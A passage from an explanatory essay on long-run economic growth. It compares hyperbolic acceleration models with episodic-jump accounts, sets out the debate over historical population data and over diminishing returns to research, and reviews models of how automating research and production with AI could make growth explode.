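The last column shows how better technology changes what a given investment yields. For population and skills, the small exponents represent parents having fewer children and educating them more. For technology, the −0.5 means each advance makes the next one harder. This exponent corresponds to β = 1.5 in the idea production function, with research spending as R and λ = 1.

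To see why growth accelerates anyway, suppose that technology doubles once. Output doubles immediately. Some of the extra output goes into capital, population and skills, which raise output again, and the cycle repeats. Only natural resources stay fixed, and their exponent is just 0.1. By the time the other inputs have caught up, output and research spending are both 2^10, or about a thousand, times their original levels. Keeping technology growing at its original rate would take only 2^β times as much spending, or 2.8 times as much if β = 1.5, so technology grows faster than before.

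With these values, acceleration is possible as long as β is below 10. This is the same condition as in Kremer's model, where the returns to research had to exceed land's share, here 0.1. Jones estimates β at about 3 for the US economy, measuring research by the number of scientists the spending could hire. Roodman recalculates it using spending adjusted for consumer prices and gets 4.0, still far below the limit. Diminishing returns to research by themselves therefore don't rule out acceleration.

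Constant growth requires β to be exactly 10. If β is lower, growth speeds up, unless the economy starts out too small to replace its losses, in which case it shrinks. If β is higher, growth dies away. No economic force pushes β towards 10, so steady growth is almost never stable in a model where every input responds to output.

These results depend on population responding to output. If it doesn't, a doubling of technology eventually raises output about sixfold instead of a thousandfold, and growth accelerates only if β is below about 2.5. Roodman's illustrative value of 1.5 meets this condition, but the modern estimate of 4.0 doesn't. If β is 4.0 and population grows at a constant rate regardless of output, output growth also settles at a constant rate. The two kinds of model therefore differ mainly in whether some essential input grows independently of the economy.

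Diminishing returns look much weaker in the long historical series. From B = 0.55, Roodman infers a value equivalent to β of about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.18. The conversion is rough because it treats the whole economy as already close to an explosion and leaves out fixed resources. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find over the last 50 years, but there is no clear trend over the longer span.

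### Explosion and collapse

The full model is sensitive to its starting values. When Roodman sets the initial population to 1 and technology, capital and skills to 0.03117 each, the simulated economy hardly changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800. When he lowers the last three values by 0.3%, to 0.03107, the economy decays and never recovers. He chose the higher value to make the explosion fall near the industrial revolution, so the date isn't evidence for the model. However, the model itself produces the long stagnation followed by a sudden rise.

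In another version, natural resources can run out. They regrow by 0.1% a year, while production uses 0.01 units of them for each unit of output. At first the economy is tiny and resources accumulate, which makes the explosion happen about 1,000 years earlier. As output explodes, it consumes resources much faster than they regrow. The stock collapses and output falls to zero with it.

Roodman hopes this outcome is unrealistic, and the model leaves out ways of avoiding it. The share of output that people invest and the damage done by each unit of output are both fixed, so people in the simulation can't switch to cleaner energy or conserve a resource as it becomes scarce. He includes the example to show that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years, as the historical data suggest, without the model ever predicting infinite output.

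He therefore reads the 2047 date as a sign of instability rather than a forecast. He thinks the equation neglects the time innovations take to spread, people's ability to change how they invest, and the limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior. The 10^−69 figure does not account for any of these.

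## Whether the historical data show steady acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer and Roodman each fitted a single equation to thousands of years of historical data and concluded that growth sped up as the world's population or economy got larger. Growth may instead have been slow for millennia and then jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts depend on which account is right, because a relationship that held for 12,000 years might continue, while a single jump gives less reason to expect another.

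In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, found very little evidence for steady acceleration. He thinks a one-off change fits the figures at least as well, and that nobody knows much about growth before modern times. Roodman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied at length. They disagree with him more about what follows from the data than about its quality.

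### Guesses about early populations

As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer argues that errors would tend to hide a link between population and growth, but this holds only if the errors are random. In Christiano's summary of the objection, authors made up many of the figures, often guided by their own ideas of how populations grow. Errors of that kind can create a trend in the data.

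Even a modest error in a population estimate can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. The estimates Kremer used put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and about 420 million around 1500. The average growth rate between two dates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later population to the earlier one, divided by the number of years between them. The table repeats this calculation with the year 1 estimate multiplied and divided by 1.5. Christiano thinks the real error could easily be larger.

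| True population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 CE | Second rate relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (estimate too high) | 0.033% | 0.087% | 2.6 times |
| 170 million (estimate correct) | 0.037% | 0.060% | 1.6 times |
| 255 million (estimate too low) | 0.042% | 0.033% | 0.8 times |

An error in the population estimate for the year 1 barely changes the earlier growth rate, because it is spread over 10,000 years. It changes the later rate about seven times as much, because that rate covers only 1,500 years. If the true population was 229 million, 35% above the estimate, growth did not speed up between the two periods.

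Christiano accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show whether growth was accelerating. He doesn't think this helps the case for a few jumps much, because growth in that period also fitted the hyperbolic model badly, so discarding the figures removes evidence against steady acceleration as well as evidence for it.

Garfinkel also estimated the scale exponent B from the population data, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one period at a time. The estimate was not clearly above zero until the data extended to about 1750; with data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer periods more weight made B clearly positive, but mainly because of one period, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when population supposedly hardly grew. Without that period, B was again indistinguishable from zero until the data reached around the Industrial Revolution.

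Adding the modern data makes B positive, but a single jump in the growth rate would also make it positive. Suppose population doesn't grow before 1700 and grows by a steady 2% a year afterwards. Growth is then fast only when population is large, so the regression gives a positive B even though size has no effect on growth.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, when he should have tested whether it exceeds zero, since any positive value gives hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. His interval for the data up to 1700 rules out a B of one but not a B of 0.3, so it can't distinguish exponential growth from a weaker form of hyperbolic growth.

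Roodman also objected that Garfinkel never specified how the random errors behave. Without that, any curve can be said to fit, because whatever it misses can be attributed to error. A wrong curve usually misses in the same direction for a long time, and Kremer had at least checked for that.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can use radiocarbon dates to estimate past populations without relying on old guesses. Living things take in a little radioactive carbon, which decays after they die, so the amount left in bone or charcoal indicates its age. In 1987 John Rick proposed using the number of dated finds as a sign of population. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP* gives his reasoning as "more people = more sites = more" dates. Each date is a range of possible years. Researchers add up the ranges for a whole region and estimate population growth from the slope of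 the resulting curve.

One difficulty is that older remains are more likely to have rotted or washed away. *Highly diverse Bronze Age population dynamics in Central-Southern Europe* uses Surovell and colleagues' formula for this loss. According to the formula, a population that never changed would leave about 1.8 times as many datable remains from 5000 BCE as from 10,000 BCE. That would look like growth of 0.012% a year, more than twice the 0.005% that Kremer's figures show for the same period. Archaeologists can correct for the loss, but the correction may be larger than the growth they want to measure.

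Converting radiocarbon dates to calendar years also creates false peaks and troughs. Researchers check for these by simulating dates spread evenly over time and seeing which peaks and troughs still appear.

Archaeologists also sample unevenly. A well-funded project may date many finds from one site, while a rescue dig dates one or two from a site of similar size. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* describes the usual remedy of merging dates from one site that are close in time. This stops well-funded digs from dominating the curve, but it gives a large settlement the same weight as a small one.

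Finally, *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* notes that the dates may track how much energy a society used, which doesn't rise in proportion to its population. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* (2025) describes the method as criticized almost as widely as it is used. Researchers continue to use it because nothing else is as readily available for so many places and periods.

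Garfinkel relied on published graphs of the radiocarbon data and did not analyse the data statistically. Most of the graphs show a short burst of rapid growth, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. During the millennia containing these bursts, growth was about as fast as is usually estimated for 1 to 1500 CE, which is not what steady acceleration predicts.

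*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) shows a similar pattern in 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean. Activity began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 7,500 years ago and then declined for a thousand years. It grew markedly again from about 4,200 years ago. The curve is hard to interpret after about 700 BCE, because archaeologists use radiocarbon less systematically for later periods. Radiocarbon dates therefore provide little evidence about the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, which are the most disputed.

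Christiano doubts the bursts mean much. When he fitted growth models with random shocks, individual simulated histories looked much like these graphs. He also distrusts the dates from periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind, as they did when they took up farming. Garfinkel himself puts the chance that the dates are useless for this question at about one in three. Roodman liked this evidence best, since it suggests that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions.

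Newer archaeological work supports parts of both accounts. According to *A model of long-term population growth* (2024), populations grew roughly exponentially on nearly every continent, among foragers as well as farmers, with interruptions from declines and level periods lasting from centuries to a few millennia. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent grew about as fast as hunter-gatherer populations in western North America until well after the ice age, which counts against a sharp jump when farming began.

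*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) comes closest to Kremer. It attributes repeated waves of accelerating growth to feedback between population and technology, and treats industrial growth as another such wave with fossil fuels added. But the earlier waves ended in crisis or decline, so even this account doesn't describe one long acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

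In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson offers the best-known alternative to steady acceleration. He divides two million years of world output into three periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. In each period, output grows more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson uses the output series by Brad De Long, who has called the numbers in his own long-run table "guesses". He replaced De Long's figures from before 10,000 BCE with two newer population estimates, so there is very little data behind the hunting period.

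In the simplest version of the model, output is a sum of exponentials. A fast-growing mode exists from early on but is too small to notice, until it overtakes the slower one. This version needs four terms, and Hanson finds one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, hard to interpret. He prefers to combine only three terms, joining an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

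With a = 1 this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson chose the starting sizes, the growth rates and a value of a for each transition to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The table gives the results from the May 2000 version of the paper.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Speed relative to previous mode |
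|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140 times |

The hunting mode is compared with the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. The estimate of *a* is 2.4 for the switch to farming, perhaps because farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour. The estimate for the switch to industry is 0.094, which makes the transition so slow that the world was still in the middle of it in 2020.

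Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite in 2004. His model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while Roodman's equation has four. Christiano argues that a model with so many more parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong.

He also points out that three plain exponentials fit very poorly after 1500, the only period with fairly reliable data, because growth rose gradually over those centuries. *Footprints to singularity* (2021) likewise finds that exponential growth fits world population poorly after 1500. A hyperbola fits all the data, but the paper rejects it for lacking a physical rationale.

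Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Potatoes and maize from the Americas raised the Old World's population from the sixteenth century on, and such an event may be weak evidence about the underlying trend. Hanson's parameter *a* allows for a gradual transition, but it is one of the extra parameters Christiano objects to.

Hanson's model, like Roodman's, overpredicts recent growth. Its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, which means growth of about 11% a year. In 2020, when the industrial and farming modes contribute equally, the model implies growth about halfway between their rates, or 5.5%. Actual growth has stayed below 4% since 2022.

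### What a next jump would mean

Hanson uses the past jumps to estimate the next one. If it speeds up growth by as much as one of the last three did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range comes from only three ratios, one of which compares the growth of brains with the growth of economies. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess, but notes that there is no strong reason to expect the growth modes to follow a pattern. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

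The timing of the next mode is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson's preferred model, when fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. That fit gave almost the same doubling time for industry as the full data did, but it put the transition 40 years too late.

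Roodman points out that a future of jumps isn't necessarily calmer than one of steady acceleration. After a mode that doubles output every few weeks, the next jump could come within days. Suppose each mode lasts for nine doublings and is 150 times faster than the last. At industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, nine doublings take 57 years. The next nine take 20 weeks, and the nine after that take less than a day. All the modes after industry would together take less than five months, so output would again become infinite at a finite date.

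The argument depends on the jumps continuing, and Roodman knows of no simple theory that generates them. He also thinks there is a significant chance that they are all in the past. Garfinkel thinks someone convinced of the episodic account could still reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, since growth has already jumped twice. But he expects that estimate to be lower than the one a hyperbolic curve gives.

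### Why Britain, and when

Garfinkel leans towards a one-off change partly because most economic historians do. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with something like 30 times as many people and a similarly advanced economy, made little technological progress in the same period. If more people meant more inventions, we would expect it to have started in China. He also lists barriers that held back every country before then, such as having to get nearly all energy from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood. Removing such a barrier could raise growth suddenly without any long-running acceleration.

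Christiano thinks Europe was already exceptional by 1700. Its population grew by about 60% between 1000 and 1500 and by another 60% between 1500 and 1700, faster than any earlier era could have sustained for long. China's population also grew quickly, and he suspects that China would have industrialized within a few centuries of Europe. That gap is small in a model where random events shift dates by about 500 years. Garfinkel answers that China's growth came largely from American crops and newly cleared land. By one set of estimates, China's industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and its real income per person fell by about a quarter.

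A model that allows for errors of 500 years, as Christiano's defence does, can be consistent with the Chinese case, but it explains little about why industry started when and where it did.

England has better records than most of the world, and they allow a closer look at the timing. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate its total factor productivity from 1250 to 1870 using population and real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices. As in Kremer's model, a larger population lowers wages because land is limited. Their simplest version of this relationship is

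log W = constant + log A − 0.7·log L

where W is the real wage, A is technology and L is the number of workers. They estimate the 0.7 by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s, before and after the Black Death. At that value, losing half the workers raises wages by about 62%. Any change in wages that population doesn't explain counts as a change in technology.

Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose. Then population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, so technology had barely improved in between. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above what the old relationship implied for a given population.

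In the main estimate, technology does not grow before about 1600, then grows by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The 5% figure allows for land mattering less once coal replaced firewood and animal power. Without that allowance, growth in that period is 16% per decade.

Bouscasse and colleagues assume that the average growth rate changed only twice, once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810, so their results look like a series of steps. Their method can date a break but cannot distinguish one from gradual acceleration. Their results also cannot rule out the slow early growth in Kremer's model. His population figures imply that technology improved by about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is within the range of about −1% to +1% estimated for England before 1600.

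They also find that English population responded weakly to income. They estimate that more than a century after a plague, half of the population loss still remained. Kremer's assumption that population settles at the level technology can support may hold roughly over thousands of years, but population in any one century is a poor guide to technology.

World population growth sped up in modern times, and no plausible error in the data would remove this increase. Population grew by about 0.25% a year between 1500 and 1800, and by about 0.7% a year between 1800 and 1950. Even if the estimate for 1500 is too low by a factor of 1.5, growth over those first three centuries was still 0.12% a year, nearly three times the average from 10,000 BCE to 1500. Existing figures cannot show whether growth was already speeding up in the millennia before 1500.

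## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen to 0.83%. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, at the slope Kremer estimated, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by 4.3% a year.

Demographers call this change the demographic transition. As a society gets richer, fewer children die, and its population grows faster for some decades. Then parents start having fewer children, partly because schooling is expensive and time away from work costs more when wages are high. Population growth rises with income at first and later falls, whereas in Kremer's Malthusian model higher income always makes population grow faster.

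Population growth slowed in the leading economies before it slowed in the world as a whole. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. World population growth kept speeding up until 1968 because many poorer countries were still in the early phase of the demographic transition, when population growth rises. The link from output to the number of inventors therefore weakened first in the richer countries, which did most of the research.

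Richer societies can also spend more on research, which might have kept the loop going without extra births. Suppose a country spends a fraction q of its output Y on research and pays each researcher a wage w. The number of researchers is then

R = q·Y/w

Wages tend to rise in step with output per person, Y/N, where N is the population. Output therefore cancels out, leaving R proportional to q·N. If output doubles while q and the population stay the same, the research budget doubles, but so do researchers' salaries, and the country employs as many researchers as before. Before the transition, extra output increased the number of researchers by raising N. Afterwards, a country could still get more researchers by raising q, but it can't do that forever.

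### More researchers, same growth rate

US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and by about 2% a year over the last 150 years. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that this steadiness needs an explanation, because wars, tariffs and educational booms would be very unlikely to cancel out by chance. Romer's 1990 model offers one. In that model β is zero, so a constant number of researchers is enough to produce steady growth.

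Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States grew from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by the late 1980s. In Romer's model, five times as many researchers should produce five times the growth rate, so growth should have risen from 2% a year to 10%, but it did not rise at all.

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) shows that the number of researchers in 18 rich countries doubled between 1980 and 2010. But total factor productivity in those countries grew by about 1% a year until 2000 and more slowly after that.

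### Why steady growth takes ever more research

Jones resolved the puzzle by letting β be greater than zero. The growth rate of technology, R^λ/A^β, then stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research effort grows at the rate g_R and technology at the rate g_A, the top grows at λ·g_R and the bottom at β·g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β)·g_R = r·g_R

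In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. If it grows faster than that, further improvements get harder more quickly than research effort increases, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth speeds up until it reaches that rate.

With r = 0.32 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year. Income per person grows faster than technology because people also accumulate capital. If capital's share of production is one-third, income per person grows by 1.3% divided by two-thirds, or about 1.9% a year, which is close to the historical US rate. The agreement is not an independent test, since this value of r comes from US research and productivity data.

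The formula also explains why the extra researchers Jones counted did not speed up growth. A fivefold increase between 1950 and 1987 is a steady rise of about 4.4% a year, and a steady rise in research effort produces steady growth in technology. If λ = 1, a single doubling of research effort would double the growth rate at first, but growth would gradually return to its old rate, leaving technology only about 25% more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

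A country can raise research effort faster than its population for a long time by sending more people to university and more graduates into research. Once those shares stop rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. At today's world population growth of 0.83% a year, r = 0.32 implies technology growth of about 0.27% a year. If research effort stopped growing, technology growth would fall from 1.3% a year to about 0.65% after 25 years and 0.26% after a century.

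The formula gives steady growth only if research effort rises at a constant rate, and it doesn't explain why effort would do so for so long. Jones proposed population growth as the ultimate source of steady growth. Roodman objects that US population growth fell fourfold over two centuries while growth in income per person held up. A rising share of researchers could have made up the difference, but only if the two trends happened to offset each other closely for generations. Roodman therefore can't rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure from acceleration, lasting a century or so, or that it is the start of a slowdown.

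### Measuring how much harder ideas are to find

Another answer economists gave to Jones's puzzle is that researchers may spread out over more kinds of products as an economy grows. Research effort per product could then stay constant, and so could the growth rate, without ideas becoming harder to find for any one product. Economists can't distinguish this from diminishing returns using national totals alone. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore examined individual products, such as computer chips and corn, as well as the whole US economy.

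Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. It would be constant if β were zero. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so a company that spends $10 million a year when that wage is $100,000 has 100 effective researchers. The OECD notes that this is not a headcount, because the spending also pays for equipment and materials.

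For the whole economy, research spending is measured as investment in intellectual property, which includes software as well as research and development. Effective research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or a little over 4% a year, while TFP growth has fallen by nearly half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double about every 14 years to keep growth constant.

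Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the average growth rate of technology gives β. For the US economy, that is 5.1% divided by about 1.6%, or 3.1. The table gives some other results. The last column assumes λ = 1, so r is 1/β.

| Case | Measure of progress | Research productivity, change per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, from the 1930s | TFP | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
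| Computer chips, from 1971 | Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only | Yield per acre | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, including farm chemicals | Yield per acre | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Cotton, including farm chemicals | Yield per acre | +1.3% | below zero | – |
| New drugs, from 1970 | Drugs approved | −3.5% | – | – |
| Cancer, effort counted in publications | Years of life saved | −0.6% | – | – |
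| Cancer, effort counted in clinical trials | Years of life saved | −5.7% | – | – |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β because the fall was spread over much more progress. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times.

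The two values of r can't be compared directly, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the output of anything the chip is used for. An r of 5 means that chip density responds strongly to research, not that the economy would grow 15 times as fast if everyone researched chips.

The farm results depend on which research is counted. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose more than 20-fold counting only seed breeding and engineering, and about 6-fold counting pesticides and fertilizers too, while yields grew no faster. Clancy points out in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that the results for cotton and wheat are less clear, since research effort on them was roughly constant for long periods. By the wider measure, research productivity in cotton rose slightly.

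Spending on drug research rose about ninefold from 1970, while research productivity fell elevenfold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of five. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues compare the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications or clinical trials on the disease. For cancer, the estimated yearly fall in research productivity differs almost tenfold depending on which of the two they count. Neither approved drugs nor years of life saved give an obvious level of technology to put into the equation, so the medical cases support the direction of the trend but don't yield a β.

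Nintil, a research blog, reports that a follow-up study applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found the same decline as in the United States.

### Objections to the estimates

Ekerdt and Wu accept that research productivity fell but attribute much of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, those who joined later were less able on average, so counting researchers overstates how much research effort grew.

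Ability can't be observed directly, so it is inferred from earnings. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs between 2010 and 2015 had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, and graduates who moved into research had earned about 20% more than those who remained in other jobs. Researchers close to leaving the field therefore seem less able than the average researcher, while graduates close to entering it seem more able than the average graduate in other jobs. Earnings among graduates also became more unequal as the share of workers with a degree rose from 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017, which suggests that universities were admitting people with a wider range of ability.

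From these patterns, they estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The expansion of universities explains most of the decline. A drop in the share of graduates who went into research slightly raised average ability.

In a newer version with data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu find that, after this adjustment, research productivity fell half as much as earlier studies found. That would reduce β for the US economy from 3.1 to about 1.6 and raise r from 0.32 to about 0.6. The 2024 version gives a similar result and implies that long-run growth is 1.85 times as high as the unadjusted estimates imply, or about 0.5 percentage points more per year. The extra growth would double income per person over 138 years.

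The method assumes that pay reflects research ability and that the distribution of ability in the population has not changed since 1960. As a separate check, a July 2026 appendix by Ekerdt and Wu compares groups of inventors by the date of their first patent. The work of inventors who started in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations from other patents than the work of those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and number of coauthors. The appendix notes another possible cause, which is that new inventors may have more existing knowledge to learn before they can contribute. This would be a form of diminishing returns.

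Other critics dispute the measure of progress. *The Rising Returns to R&D* uses census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that a given increase in research raises a firm's productivity much more than it used to. It attributes slow overall growth to inventions becoming obsolete sooner because rival firms replace them. A firm can then gain a lot from research while the economy gains little, since part of the firm's gain comes at the expense of its rivals.

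*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Teresa Fort and colleagues, follows US firms over more than four decades. It measures ideas by patents and separates the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth. According to a summary by EIG, a US think tank, firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and the link from ideas to firm growth has been fairly stable. Fort and colleagues find that firm growth has weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting.

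If other forces slowed TFP growth, Bloom and colleagues were wrong to attribute the slowdown to research. But the slowdown accounts for only a small part of their estimate of β. Even if TFP growth had not slowed, a 23-fold rise in research effort would still mean a 23-fold fall in research productivity, and β would be about 2.6 instead of 3.1. For β to be zero, the contribution of ideas to growth would need to have risen 23-fold while other forces cancelled almost all of the increase.

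Bloom and colleagues also mean something different by "harder to find" than their critics do. When β lies between zero and one, a researcher may produce more ideas than before while each idea adds a smaller percentage to a larger stock of technology. Patents per research dollar could therefore rise even though steady growth takes more and more research. Firms may also have become more willing to patent what they find.

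Duplicated effort matters less for the long-run growth rate. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1, meaning no duplication. If λ were 0.5, the same history would imply a β of about 1.6, but r would still be 0.32, because only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady growth.

### What follows for research by machines

Those who doubt that AI will accelerate growth can point to the 23-fold increase in research effort, which did not speed up growth. Diminishing returns may offset the work of many machine researchers in the same way.

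However, the formula for long-run growth gives a steady rate for any β above zero. If r had been 5 for the whole economy, research effort growing by 4% a year would have produced technology growth of 20% a year, with no acceleration. We would therefore expect no acceleration whenever research effort grows at a steady rate, however high the returns to research are. We can't infer from the lack of acceleration what would happen if research effort grew with output.

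That depends on the size of r and on which other inputs also grow. For AI systems that improve their own software on a fixed stock of computing power, the threshold is one. Both 0.32 and the ability-adjusted 0.6 are below it, if software resembles the economy as a whole. In Kremer's and Roodman's models, the threshold is the share of land or natural resources in production. An r of 0.32 is well above that threshold if the share is 0.1 and roughly equal to it if the share is one-third.

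The other reading is that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because the economy lacked researchers whose number grows with output. In the equation R = q·Y/w, human wages rise with income and cancel the effect of a larger research budget. The price of machine researchers would not have to rise with income, so doubling output could pay for at least twice as much research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth despite 150 years of stability. Davidson and colleagues find that automation can offset diminishing returns because improvements in one research field speed up others and higher output pays for more research.

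The spread of computers has been a partial test of this reading. Since the 1950s, computers have taken over much of the calculation that researchers once did by hand, and the cost of that calculation has fallen enormously, yet economy-wide growth did not accelerate. Those who expect an explosion can reply that people still did the rest of the work, so the number of researchers continued to limit progress. This is consistent with the record, but it also implies that automating even a large part of research may not be enough to accelerate growth.

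## What the models say when machines do the work

Economists divide production into tasks, each done by people or machines, to work out how much machines would have to do before growth accelerates.

Most of this work builds on a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, which Aghion and colleagues present in a simple form. Producing goods takes many tasks, and each task receives a fixed share of total spending. People can do any task. Once someone has found a way to automate a task, capital, such as a machine, can do it instead. Output is then

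Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where A is technology, K is capital, L is the number of workers, and a is the share of tasks that machines do. Automating a task raises a. This shifts weight from labour, which doesn't grow when output does, to capital, which does, because people invest part of what they produce.

Suppose the number of workers is constant and people always invest the same fraction of output, as Aghion and colleagues assume in all their cases. Capital eventually grows as fast as output. If technology grows at the rate g, output growth is g plus a times output growth, which works out as

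output growth = g/(1−a)

If technology grows by 1.3% a year, output grows by 1.95% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.6% when they do half, and 13% when they do nine-tenths. Each step of automation raises the growth rate permanently, but growth stays exponential as long as people do some of the tasks and technology's growth rate doesn't change.

### Why a century of automation left growth steady

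Zeira's formula doesn't fit the twentieth century. Machines had been taking over tasks since the spinning jenny, so the growth rate and the share of income going to owners of capital should both have risen, but in the United States both were roughly stable for most of the century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep the automated share of tasks constant.

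Aghion and colleagues instead drop the assumption that each task receives a fixed share of spending. They treat tasks as essential, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one, so cheap output from one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. When machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as has happened with food. If σ is 0.5 and machines do a fraction f of the tasks, output (with A set to one) is

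Y = 1 / [f²/K + (1−f)²/L]

The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is (f/(1−f))²·(L/K). Automation raises this ratio and a larger stock of capital lowers it. If the automated share, f, rises from 50% to 75%, capital per worker must rise ninefold to keep the ratio the same.

Now suppose that machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year. The same workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the amount of output they can support, L/(1−f)², grows by 2% a year. In the long run the economy also grows by 2% a year, even though technology improves in no other way and automation is never complete. Capital's share of income settles at the sum of the growth and depreciation rates, divided by the share of output invested. With 5% depreciation and 21% of output invested, this share is one-third, about the value that Aghion and colleagues find in their simulation.

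The result holds only if automation is the only source of progress. Automation also must not run too far ahead of investment, or capital's share approaches 100%. Growth accelerates in a second simulation, where other technology also improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to hold capital's share constant. To get closer to the historical record, Aghion and colleagues alternate 30 years of automation with 30 years without any. This produces periods of slow growth with a high capital share, which they call "at least superficially similar" to recent US experience.

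These simulations show that growth can stay steady during a long period of automation. They don't explain why growth was steady, because Aghion and colleagues chose the pace of automation and had no strong view about what determines it. Past stability is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI made automation much faster.

### When machines do all the work in one sector

If machines do every task in the production of goods, labour drops out and output is Y = A·K. Let s be the fraction of output that people invest and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. The growth rate of output is

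g + s·A − δ

and it rises with A. Suppose that A is 0.4, people invest 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and technology grows by 1.3% a year. Output then grows by 6.3% a year. When technology has doubled, 53 years later, output grows by 16.3% a year, and after another 53 years by 36.3%. Growth accelerates without limit but remains finite at every date, which is a Type I explosion.

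Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never improved, the economy in the example would grow by 5% a year, because machines would keep building more machines. If A were below 0.2, machines would wear out faster than the economy replaced them, and the capital stock would shrink until technology improved.

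People might also invest less as they become richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that this would not normally stop the acceleration. The return on saving is A, so better technology increases the reward for waiting. Ignoring depreciation, a person who chooses when to spend will let consumption grow at the rate (A − d)/η, where d measures their impatience and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If η is constant, consumption growth rises with A. The acceleration ends only if η increases quickly and without limit as people get richer.

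The result is stronger if machines do all the research and people still make all the goods. Output is A·L, the economy invests part of it in machines, and the machines produce ideas:

dA/dt = K·A^(1−β)

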